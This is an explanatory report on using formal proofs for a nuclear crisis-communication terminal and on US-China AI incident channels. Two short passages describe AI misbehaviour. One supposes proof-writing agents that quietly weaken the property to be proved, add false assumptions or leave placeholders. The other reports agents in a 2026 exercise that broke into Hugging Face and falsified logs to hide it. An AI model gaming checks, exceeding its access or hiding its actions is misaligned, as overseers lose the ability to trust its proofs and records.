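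Testing found 16 bugs, and the proof then exposed another 160 in the C code and about 300 in the design and specification. The group spent two months on testing and 12 person-years on the proof, so these counts aren't a fair comparison of the two methods. Still, about two-thirds of the bugs the proof exposed were in the group's description of what the kernel should do, and tests written from that description might well have repeated the mistakes.

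Heiser gave the cost as $6 million, compared with $87 million for a conventional evaluation at one of the highest levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. The two processes produce different kinds of evidence, so the prices are only loosely comparable. He also estimated that the group could verify a similar kernel in 6 person-years, roughly what careful engineering without a proof would take.

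Research on the group's proofs found that their length rises with the square of the size of the statement, so twice as much specification needs about four times as much proof. Scaling down from seL4, whose specification has 4,900 lines, a program with a 600-line specification would need about 2,500 lines of proof. The smallest system in Heiser's comparison has a specification of that size but needed 5,000 lines of proof, even with an automatic solver. He suspects that small projects involve fixed work that the rule leaves out.

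Even so, the rule is a reason to build a terminal from small, separate programs. If engineers could divide one specification into four equal and independent parts, the total proof would shrink to about a quarter. In practice, the parts would have to communicate, which adds specification and reduces the saving. The seL4 kernel itself can't benefit much, because nearly all of its parts depend on one another.

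### Proofs about cryptography

The receiver's proof assumes that nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. Cryptographers can reduce this to an assumption about the cipher alone. For AES-256-GCM, the encryption planned for CATALINK, the result looks roughly like this:

chance of a forgery ≤ ε + q(ℓ + 1)/2¹²⁸

q is the number of forged messages the attacker tries, ℓ is the message length in blocks of 16 characters, and ε is the attacker's chance of telling the cipher's output from random data. For a billion attempts with a 1,000-character notice, the second term is about 2 in 10²⁸. The first term is assumed to be small. Nobody has proved that ε is small for AES, though decades of attacks have failed to show otherwise.

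For a long time, researchers proved the designs of cryptographic protocols secure while programmers wrote the code separately, and many flaws came from the code. *OwlC* (Singh, Gancher and Parno, 2025) describes a tool that connects the design proof to the code. An engineer writes the protocol in a language called Owl, which labels each value as secret or public. A checker proves that an attacker with realistic computing power can't violate those labels by reading and altering messages, as long as the underlying ciphers are sound.

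OwlC translates the approved design twice, into a specification and into fast code in the Rust programming language. A separate program, Verus, then proves that the code matches the specification. Each network operation needs a permit, which the code can use only once and only where the design calls for it. If a faulty translation added a line that sent the secret key over the network, that line would have no permit and the proof would fail. Engineers therefore don't have to trust the complicated program that generates the fast code, but they still have to trust Owl, Verus, the Rust compiler and the simpler program that writes the specification.

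Singh and colleagues tried this on WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private network connections. The tool generated about 6,500 lines of Rust and specification from 910 lines of Owl. Checking the design took 11 minutes and checking the code took 13 seconds, and nobody had to write proofs by hand for the generated code. In a test over a simulated network, the generated version was at most 6% slower than the fast version of WireGuard used for comparison.

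Singh and colleagues' proof shows that the other party sent every message the receiver accepts, provided nobody has stolen the keys. It does not show that the receiver accepts each message only once, although earlier researchers had proved this for WireGuard's design. Singh and colleagues consider the properties they proved strong enough for most realistic uses. A crisis link is an exception because it must rule out repeated notices, the attack that the faulty restart allowed.

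The other large example, an encryption standard called HPKE, may suit a crisis link better. In the verified version, each message depends on both a shared secret and the two sides' public keys, so a thief who obtained only the shared secret could not read or forge messages. This might also help decide whether CATALINK's users should exchange shared keys or public ones.

### The HACMS trials

The best-known attempt to break such software took place about ten years ago, as part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to separate the helicopter's essential functions from the rest. Some components had full proofs, and others were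 written in languages that prevent common errors.

Professional attackers had easily taken over the original quadcopter. In a 2015 trial of the rebuilt helicopter, DARPA gave them six weeks and control of a less critical part of its computer system, a better starting point than a real attacker could expect. They failed to break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system.

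The trials show that the method works on real machines, but they have the usual limits of tests. If two equally skilled teams try and both fail, one can be 95% confident only that such a team would succeed less than 78% of the time. Besides adding proofs, the engineers had changed the vehicles' design and programming languages. To find out how much the proofs contributed, DARPA would have needed a second helicopter with the same design but an unproved kernel.

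### How far AI has lowered the cost

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker rejects the wrong ones, so nobody has to trust the model or follow its reasoning. According to Galois, an engineer could try using a model this way for $20 a month, or about $100 for the best models, and expect both surprising successes and interesting failures within about two hours.

*Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes an experiment in which two commercial models turned about 8,000 lines of a topology text into 78,277 lines of Isabelle in 19 working days. One model wrote the definitions and theorems, with the placeholder "sorry" for each proof, and the other replaced the placeholders with real proofs. People intervened only occasionally.

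That is about 4,100 lines a day, whereas the seL4 group averaged about 70 per person per working day. The comparison overstates the models' advantage because they had a text to follow and may have used more lines than necessary. They were also proving known mathematics, which has no bugs to find and fix before the proof can work.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify programs that included ciphers, the TLS protocol that protects web traffic, and a messaging client. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand.

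Applying that factor to seL4's 11 person-years would give three to seven months, but the calculation would be misleading because Philipp proved functional correctness only for selected ciphers and related routines. For the rest, the proofs show that the programs won't fail with errors such as dividing by zero. That is a much weaker result, since a program can run without any such error and still accept notice 17 twice.

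The prover also missed some defects, which Philipp found by comparing results with published answers, connecting the programs to other software, and having people review the code. For example, if a specification contains the wrong constant for a cipher, a program can match the specification and still be unable to decrypt messages from other software.

In 2026 one AI system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set taken from the proofs of the seL4 kernel. But people had already worked out which theorems to prove, and the system's model may have seen the published proofs during training. The theorems it failed to prove probably include many of the hardest.

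AI may save more work in maintaining proofs than in writing the first one. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, explains that a small change to a program can break proofs in many places, and finds language models good at repairing them. A crisis terminal's software should rarely change, but when someone discovers a flaw, both governments will want the software fixed and its proof updated quickly.

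People still have to decide what to prove. An AI agent that can't prove P for the receiver might change it to "P, unless the terminal has restarted", and the checker would accept a proof of this weaker statement. An agent might also add a false assumption or leave a "sorry" in the proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a DARPA-funded project in which agents write designs, code and proofs for seL4 systems, and people validate the required properties at set points. A reviewer could check the receiver's P in a minute, but would have to read 4,900 lines of specification for a kernel like seL4.

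## What a proof does not cover

Every proof about a crisis terminal shows that the software has some property if certain assumptions hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for that kernel. The hardware must work as its makers describe. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must also be correct, because the proofs leave them out. Together they equal more than a tenth of the kernel's size. The kernel's developers consider such assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof itself, and experience with other proved software supports this view.

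### A specification can leave out the fault

In 2005 researchers proved that the exchange Wi-Fi devices use to agree on a key under the WPA2 standard was secure. In 2017 Vanhoef's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* described an attack that succeeded despite this proof. In the exchange, a laptop and a router send each other four messages. After the third, the laptop installs the new key and sets its packet counters to their starting values. If the fourth message is lost, the router sends the third again. An attacker can block the fourth message so that the laptop reinstalls the same key and resets its counters. The attacker can then replay old packets and decrypt others.

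The proof showed that the key stays secret and that each device correctly identifies the other. Both remained true during the attack, but the model used in the proof did not include the moment when a device installs the key. Windows computers and iPhones escaped this version of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard, so a device proven to follow the standard exactly would have been vulnerable.

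The restart that made the example receiver accept notice 17 twice is the same kind of mistake. It would be especially serious with AES-GCM, CATALINK's planned encryption, which must never use a message number twice. Vanhoef found that Wi-Fi devices using AES-GCM were among the worst affected.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* has since narrowed this gap by presenting the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long. The model came after the attack, though, and whoever writes the next specification will still have to work out which details matter.

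### Hardware can fail or leak

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue flight from Cancun to New Jersey suddenly pitched down without a command from the crew. Fifteen passengers went to hospital, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need a fix.

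A proof describes what a program does with the data it stored, so it no longer applies once radiation has changed that data. Engineers can extend the proof to cover some of these faults. Suppose a terminal keeps three copies of its counter and uses the value that at least two agree on. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in an hour, and the faults are independent, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in a trillion. The proof then only has to assume that at most one copy changes between checks. A nearby nuclear explosion could still damage all three copies.

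Hardware that works correctly can also leak secrets. Two programs on one processor share a cache, a small fast memory. If a program that knows the key fills the cache to signal a 1 and leaves it alone to signal a 0, another program can read the signal by timing its own work. The kernel has passed no message between them, so its confidentiality proof still holds. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read secrets in this way on most of the processors then in use.

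*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) sets out how to extend seL4's proofs to timing leaks, but notes that existing processors lacked the means to close them completely. *fence.t.s* (2024) describes a processor instruction that provides some of those means. When an experimental version of seL4 ran it at every switch between programs, tests of two caches and a branch predictor no longer detected a leak. The extended proof was still unfinished in 2026, according to a talk listed by the seL4 Foundation.

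### Proved code runs beside unproved code

In 2026, AI agents translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into the language of the proof assistant Lean and proved the result correct (Lean, 2026). The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, but that alone would also be true of a program that never compressed anything.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. An AI agent ran it 105 million times, mostly on damaged or hostile files, and found no memory errors in the proved code. It did crash the part that reads archive files, which had no proof, with a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes.

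The agent found a more serious bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, but the largest number it can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file gives *n* as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and may read far more data into that space. A crisis terminal could fail in the same way if it used the length stated in an incoming message without checking it.

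*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that used formal verification. One of the libraries implements HPKE, an encryption standard that might suit a crisis link. Nine of the flaws were in unproved code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant, were in the specifications and proofs.

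In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), one of the newer library's developers, wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi's June revision disputes that, but the two agree on where most bugs turn up. In Bhargavan's older library, users found most bugs in the 1,800 lines of connecting code that accompany 135,000 lines generated from proved source, and only two in specifications. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* found the same pattern, with most of sixteen bugs at the boundary between proved and unproved code and two in specifications. A government buying a terminal should therefore ask for a list of everything unproved and have its testers start there.

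Device drivers belong high on that list. A network card can often write directly to a computer's memory, and a faulty driver could let it overwrite the kernel. The American firm Galois has verified an existing Ethernet driver for seL4, along with a model of the device based on its datasheet. Researchers in Sydney prefer to derive such models from the chip's design, because datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. Trustworthy Systems' *PISTIs-V* describes a German-funded project to combine proofs about drivers, an operating system, parts of the processor and timing leaks. If the project succeeds, a terminal's builders would have far fewer assumptions to check by hand.

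### Suppliers, people and the link itself

For decades, governments including India's and Pakistan's bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that American and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged many of its machines. A proof about the unrigged design would not have helped buyers of the rigged machines, because they received something different. Software buyers can now compile the proved source themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with what the supplier delivered, but chips are much harder to compare.

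A screen can show people something different from what they are approving. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. They had altered the web page where staff approved transfers, so the staff saw a routine transfer but put genuine signatures on a different one. Engineers can reduce this danger by extending the proof of a terminal's software to include the code that displays text, but no proof will stop an officer from believing a false message from a genuine sender.

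An enemy can also cut the link. About an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a Viasat satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Engineers can prove that a terminal never displays a forged notice even if an enemy controls the whole network, but not that a notice arrives, because the enemy may block every copy.

Even without an attacker, two governments can't be certain of acting together if any message between them may get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and better equipment can't remove it. Suppose each government will stand down its bombers only if the other certainly will. Take the shortest exchange of messages that supposedly gives them this certainty. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, so the sender must stand down either way. The receiver must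 then stand down even if the message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would work, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. In practice, one government has to move first and accept some risk.

Once a notice has arrived, engineers can prove the maximum time seL4's operations will take. Trustworthy Systems calculated this limit for an older Arm processor and is redoing the analysis for the RISC-V family that CATALINK would use.

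### The trusted computing base of nuclear deterrence

A trusted computing base is everything whose failure could break a system's security policy. For one terminal that might be a kernel, a receiver program, a chip and the people who load the keys. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, a chapter for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, apply the idea to nuclear deterrence as a whole. Their policy has three rules:

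- Authorised people can always detect threats that call for a nuclear response.
- Authorised people can always launch that response.
- Nobody else can ever launch nuclear weapons.

The trusted base then includes at least every command, communications and intelligence system whose failure could break one of the rules. Less obvious systems can matter too, such as the simulators planners use to test strategies and the networks that supply news to officials. Some satellites and intelligence systems also serve conventional forces. Security staff may examine these less closely, and an attacker may not realise they have a nuclear role.

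An attacker can also work through people. In one of the chapter's scenarios, a state uses machine learning to search a rival's procurement and logistics data for signs of what equipment the rival has installed. In another, a state tries to weaken a rival's nuclear forces by steering potential recruits toward other careers. Avin and Amadae conclude that nobody can currently guarantee the security of the whole system.

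The amount of code is part of the obstacle. The proof of seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines. If each of the 250 parts of the American system contained a million lines, which is an invented figure, proofs at that rate would take more than 300,000 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code. AI that cut the work by a factor of forty would bring this down to about 8,000. A rich state could pay for that, but the proofs would still not cover its officers or suppliers.

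The policy also allows false alarms. A warning system that reported an attack every day would satisfy all three rules, because officers would never miss a real attack and nobody would launch without authority. Avin and Amadae offer the rules as a minimum, and a fuller policy would need to forbid false alarms, but engineers can't state that requirement in a form they could prove.

The rule against unauthorised launch is the easiest to protect, because the other two depend on nearly everything working. A lock on the weapon that opens only for the right code can enforce this rule even if the satellites and networks fail, and the lock's software could be small enough to prove correct. But the lock would also open if a president misled by a false alarm ordered a launch with the right code.

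The chapter's table of protective measures lists formal verification as one of eleven entries for command and communications systems. The other eight rows omit it and list measures such as varied sensors, staff vetting and trusted suppliers. Avin and Amadae also advise states to keep machine learning out of these systems. They suggest that rivals share "provably secure digital platforms", since the United States might suffer most from a fault in Russia's command system. A jointly examined crisis terminal would be a modest first step toward such sharing.

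### What engineers can prove about a neural network

A neural network is also a program, and engineers can prove some things about it. The usual property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. If *x* is an image and *ε* is the largest permitted change to any pixel, the property is:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, label(x′) = label(x)

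A tiny invented network shows how such a proof works. It receives two measurements, brightness *a* and movement *b*, and calculates:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)  
h₂ = max(0, a − b)  
score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.8

It reports a missile if the score is above 0. When *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, the score is −0.4, so it reports none. If each measurement changes by up to 0.05, the largest possible h₁ is 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90, and the smallest possible h₂ is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. The score can't exceed −0.2, so the answer stays the same for every input in that range.

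| Permitted change | Upper limit on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.2 | Proved at once |
| 0.15 | 0.2, or −0.025 after dividing the range of *a* into four | Proved with more work |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | False: *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.45 give a score of 0.1 |

In the middle row, the simple method combines the highest h₁, which occurs only when *a* is 0.75, with the lowest h₂, which occurs only when *a* is 0.45, but *a* can't have both values at once. Dividing the range removes most of this error, but in a large network the number of cases can double with every uncertain neuron.

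Small networks with meaningful inputs are the best candidates for verification. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* covers networks that advise aircraft how to steer to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can write sensible rules that cover a wide range of encounters.

An annual competition tests verification tools on larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the next year's tools on speed and the size of network they can handle. An earlier benchmark used an image classifier with about 138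 million adjustable numbers, but the permitted changes to the input images were very small.

Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues trained one this way on a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They could prove that its answer would stay correct for only about 35% of the test images when every pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was about 53%, which would be far too low for a warning centre.

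Local robustness may also be the wrong property to prove for missile warning. If a network mistakes a patch of sunlight for a missile, a proof may show only that it makes the same mistake for every similar image. If a cloud moves by one pixel, many pixel values can change by more than the proof covers, although an officer would hardly notice the difference.

### Why "this is a missile attack" has no specification

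To prove that a classifier recognises attacks, engineers would need a specification like this one:

label(x) = "attack" if and only if x came from a real attack

A proof can handle the first half, which is about numbers, but the second half is about the world. If sunlight on a cloud and the exhaust of a missile produce exactly the same image, the classifier must give both the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them however it is trained. Extra sensors can make such coincidences rarer, but two different events could still produce the same combined data.

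Engineers can prove something weaker by replacing the world with a model of it. For example, they might show that a small network reports a missile for every flight path in a physics model, as long as the sensor noise stays below a stated limit. That would be useful evidence, but it would not cover a new type of missile or a kind of cloud missing from the model.

The word "attack" also refers to intent. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 was a real rocket but not an attack, and a missile launched by mistake may look exactly like one launched on orders. No classifier could determine intent from the image, which is partly why the two governments need to talk.

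### What engineers can prove around the model

Engineers can reason more easily about what the classifier's output can reach than about whether its judgement is correct. To show that its output can't reach a launch circuit, they list the components it has permission to write to, then the components those can write to, and so on until the list stops growing. If the launch circuit is not on the list, no output can reach it through the software, whether the classifier is right, wrong or under an enemy's control. seL4's integrity proof supports this argument by showing that programs can't exceed their permissions.

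The proof rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does not cover the people who act on what the machine displays. An officer can still see a false alarm on the screen and report it to the President, who may believe it and order the launch crews to fire.

Other properties would help the officer more. Engineers could prove that the classifier can't alter or delay the raw radar and infrared feeds, and that the screen displays "confirmed" only when both sensors independently report a launch. They could also prove that disconnecting the classifier leaves both feeds running.

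Proved separation might have prevented the American false alarm of November 1979. It would have kept the test software's simulated attack off the live screens, if someone had thought to require it. Separate computers with no cable between them would have done the same, and an inspector could have checked that without reading a proof.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to prove much more. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A simple checker would verify the proofs, as with today's AI-written proofs, so people would not have to trust the AI. The paper proposes using AI tools to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that engineers can verify.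 It also proposes hardware that runs code only if it comes with the required proof.

Dalrymple and co-authors set out a broader plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within that model. The guarantee may be a probability. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most *ε* if the model is right, and the chance that the model is seriously wrong is *δ*. Then:

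chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If *ε* is one in a billion and *δ* is 1%, the total is still about 1%. A stronger proof would barely lower it, so any substantial reduction would have to come from improving the model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, such as computer code, but much weaker ones about complicated physical systems. The threats that worry people most involve bodies, machines and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model would need accurate data about the present state of the world. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models soon enough to help.

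Dalrymple and co-authors accept that their guarantee depends on the model, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can build a good enough model for the uses that matter. That seems realistic for a weapon lock, which has few states and clear prohibitions, but a model for a warning system would have to include weather, new weapons and a rival's intentions.

Results from 2026 support the optimists about how much work proofs take. Besides the work on zlib, Anthropic announced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. Nobody could review a proof that long by hand, so relying on it means relying on the checker to be correct.

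Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the firm's researchers got Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem. When they requested a piece of text at an extremely high position, Lean's mathematical definition returned nothing, but its compiled code returned the whole text. This let them prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

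The false proof used an option that trusts compiled code, and the bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. Users can see that a proof relies on this option by listing the proof's assumptions. Developers finished fixing the problem five days after the report. Users can still rely on a simple checker, but only if they insist on the strict check, which does not trust compiled code.

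Programmers have also written several independent kernels to check Lean proofs. Washington and Moscow could each write their own and run it on the same proof about a shared terminal, without trusting the other's software or the AI that found the proof.

The same results do little to answer Dickson. They concern code and mathematics, where the specification is a string of symbols, and the failures appeared where proved code interacted with something the proof did not cover. Specialists now make similar points. In an abstract published by the seL4 Foundation, Anjana Rajan, who led policy on formal methods at the White House, warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". She wants researchers to verify how whole systems behave in abnormal and hostile conditions.

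Martin Dehnel-Wild, who set up the British government's formal methods team, blames slow adoption partly on a history of over-promising. He thinks the aim should be to make attacks so expensive that adversaries go elsewhere. That is sensible for most products but less reassuring for nuclear command, because adversaries have no alternative target and Avin and Amadae judge that states can afford even these attacks.

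The table sorts the main claims a supplier or official might make about a crisis terminal or the warning system behind it. Engineers have the methods to prove a claim marked "provable now", but they may not have proved it for a particular system.

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal never accepts the same notice twice | Provable now | Memory that survives a power cut, and a specification that covers restarts |
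| No incoming message can make the receiver program overwrite other memory | Provable now | Proofs that include the message reader, and a correct runtime and drivers |
| The classifier has no software path to a launch circuit | Provable now | Correct permissions, sound hardware and no hidden wiring |
| Simulated data can't reach the live screens | Provable now | Somebody thinking to require it |
| A small network's answer is stable within a stated distance | Provable now | Nothing about whether the answer is right |
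| Nobody without the key can forge a notice | Provable in part | The cipher's strength, which nobody has proved |
| The terminal does not leak its keys | Provable in part | Timing leaks, which the finished proofs exclude |
| The delivered terminal matches the proved design | Provable in part | Inspection of the chips |
| A large image classifier is stable | Provable in part | Very small changes, and only some images |
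| The classifier detects every missile in a physics model | Provable in part | A small network, and a model that resembles the world |
| A notice will arrive | Not provable | An enemy leaving at least one route open |
| Both sides can be certain of standing down together | Not provable | Nothing; over an unreliable link it is impossible |
| A notice is true | Not provable | The sender's honesty and knowledge |
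| The object on the screen is an attack | Not provable | Facts and intentions outside the data |
| The whole nuclear command system is secure | Not provable | People, suppliers and physical equipment as well as code |

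## Adapting existing channels or building new ones

Even a terminal with every available proof needs an office at each end and an agreement about when to use it. Governments could add AI faults to their existing agreements and centres, set up a separate channel for AI incidents, or build one link that several nuclear-armed states share. The United States and Russia did something close to the first for cyber incidents in 2013. The United States and China chose a separate channel in September 2026. The shared link exists only as proposals and a prototype.

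### Adding a subject to an existing centre

The best argument for adapting an existing line is that it is already staffed, as the American and Russian risk reduction centres are by watch officers. To use the centres for reporting AI faults, the two governments would need to agree on a form and add an entry to the officers' instructions. They would probably not need a new treaty, because the centres can already carry goodwill messages and the 1971 accidents agreement covers some warning-system faults.

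The United States and Russia have expanded the centres' work in this way before. In a joint statement at a G8 summit in Northern Ireland on 17 June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced that each country could use the centres to ask the other about cyber incidents that might look like attacks. The same package let the two countries' computer emergency teams exchange technical data about malicious software and created a telephone line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

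The United States used the centres for this purpose on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. It had already publicly accused Russia of directing the theft of emails from American political organisations. According to later reports by The Washington Post and NBC News, the United States told Russia of malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, warned that interference would be unacceptable, and added that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but gave a substantive reply only after the election, when it denied the accusation over the same channel. At the end of December, Obama imposed sanctions and expelled 35 Russian diplomats.

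The centres did what the two presidents had asked, since the message arrived and Moscow acknowledged it within a day. It is much less clear that the warning changed anything. American officials saw no attack on the vote count on election day, but Russia may never have planned one. The message was also an accusation, whereas a malfunction notice is usually an admission. A government that wants to deny an accusation has reasons to delay its reply that don't apply when it receives an admission. The episode is therefore good evidence that two rivals can add a subject to the centres with little effort, but we can infer little from it about whether Moscow would believe a notice about a faulty AI model.

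The telephone line from the same package was more fragile because its American end depended on one official, whose post the White House abolished in 2018. The centre belongs to an office that still has watch officers working in shifts.

Adapting existing channels is harder with China, which has two telephone lines to Washington and no risk reduction centre. Ruhl suggested in 2024 that the two countries could explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on those lines. He also proposed an AI version of the 1971 agreement, with clauses requiring notice of large training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems. The second kind of notice would help a good deal in a false alarm, because the receiver would already know the faulty component existed. It would also reveal military capabilities in peacetime, so it is probably the clause both sides would be least willing to accept.

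A smaller step would be for the two militaries to name a staffed office in the crisis communication memorandum they have yet to sign. China exchanges launch notices with Russia, so some of its officials must already know how to handle such formatted messages.

### Why Washington and Beijing wanted a separate channel

A separate channel makes most sense for the many AI incidents that have nothing to do with missiles. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents like these broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know whether Washington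 had sent them, which an engineer with the server logs might be able to answer but a missile-warning officer could not.

A separate channel also lets China discuss AI without entering the nuclear arms talks it has long resisted. Even so, the two governments took almost three years to agree on one.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of an emergency line for AI to the November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco. Xi seemed to want one, and the leaders authorised talks, which began in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to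 limit any capability as a trap. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem very interested.

Their interest revived in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had by then gone two years without such a dialogue, and argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

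Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the first round took place in September, alongside trade consultations. Before the summit that followed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named two risks that a formal mechanism might cover, according to the news site Arab48: agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Neither example involves a fault in a military system. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up the channel.

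### Two versions of one agreement

China published its own version of the agreement a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Next meeting of the dialogue | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
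| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
| Who answers, and at what hours | Not given | Not given |
| Nuclear systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The difference in names is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but it could matter in an argument over a nuclear fault. A classifier that distinguishes missile plumes from sunlight does one narrow job, so an official who didn't want to report its failure could argue that it isn't superintelligent. The Chinese wording would make that argument harder.

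In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report does not define "serious". Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command.

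Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be a positive thing. When they asked what he meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel.

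The next day, Bessent announced an understanding that sounds closer to nuclear command. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check it. Like earlier promises about human control, it doesn't oblige a state to report a false alarm.

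By early December, neither government had published a list of triggers, named the staff or said whether the channel covers nuclear systems, though nothing they published excludes nuclear systems. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* identifies the officials in charge as Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Their roles offer one clue about the channel's likely focus, since both also lead the trade talks and neither man's ministry runs a warning centre.

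It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks. On 24 November, a column in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described it as due that month. As of 3 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened or what it had produced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, so they may still publish terms this year.

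### What should trigger a notice, and who should send it

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raised the main questions before the Shenzhen meeting. He asked whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". Analysts have suggested answers to both.

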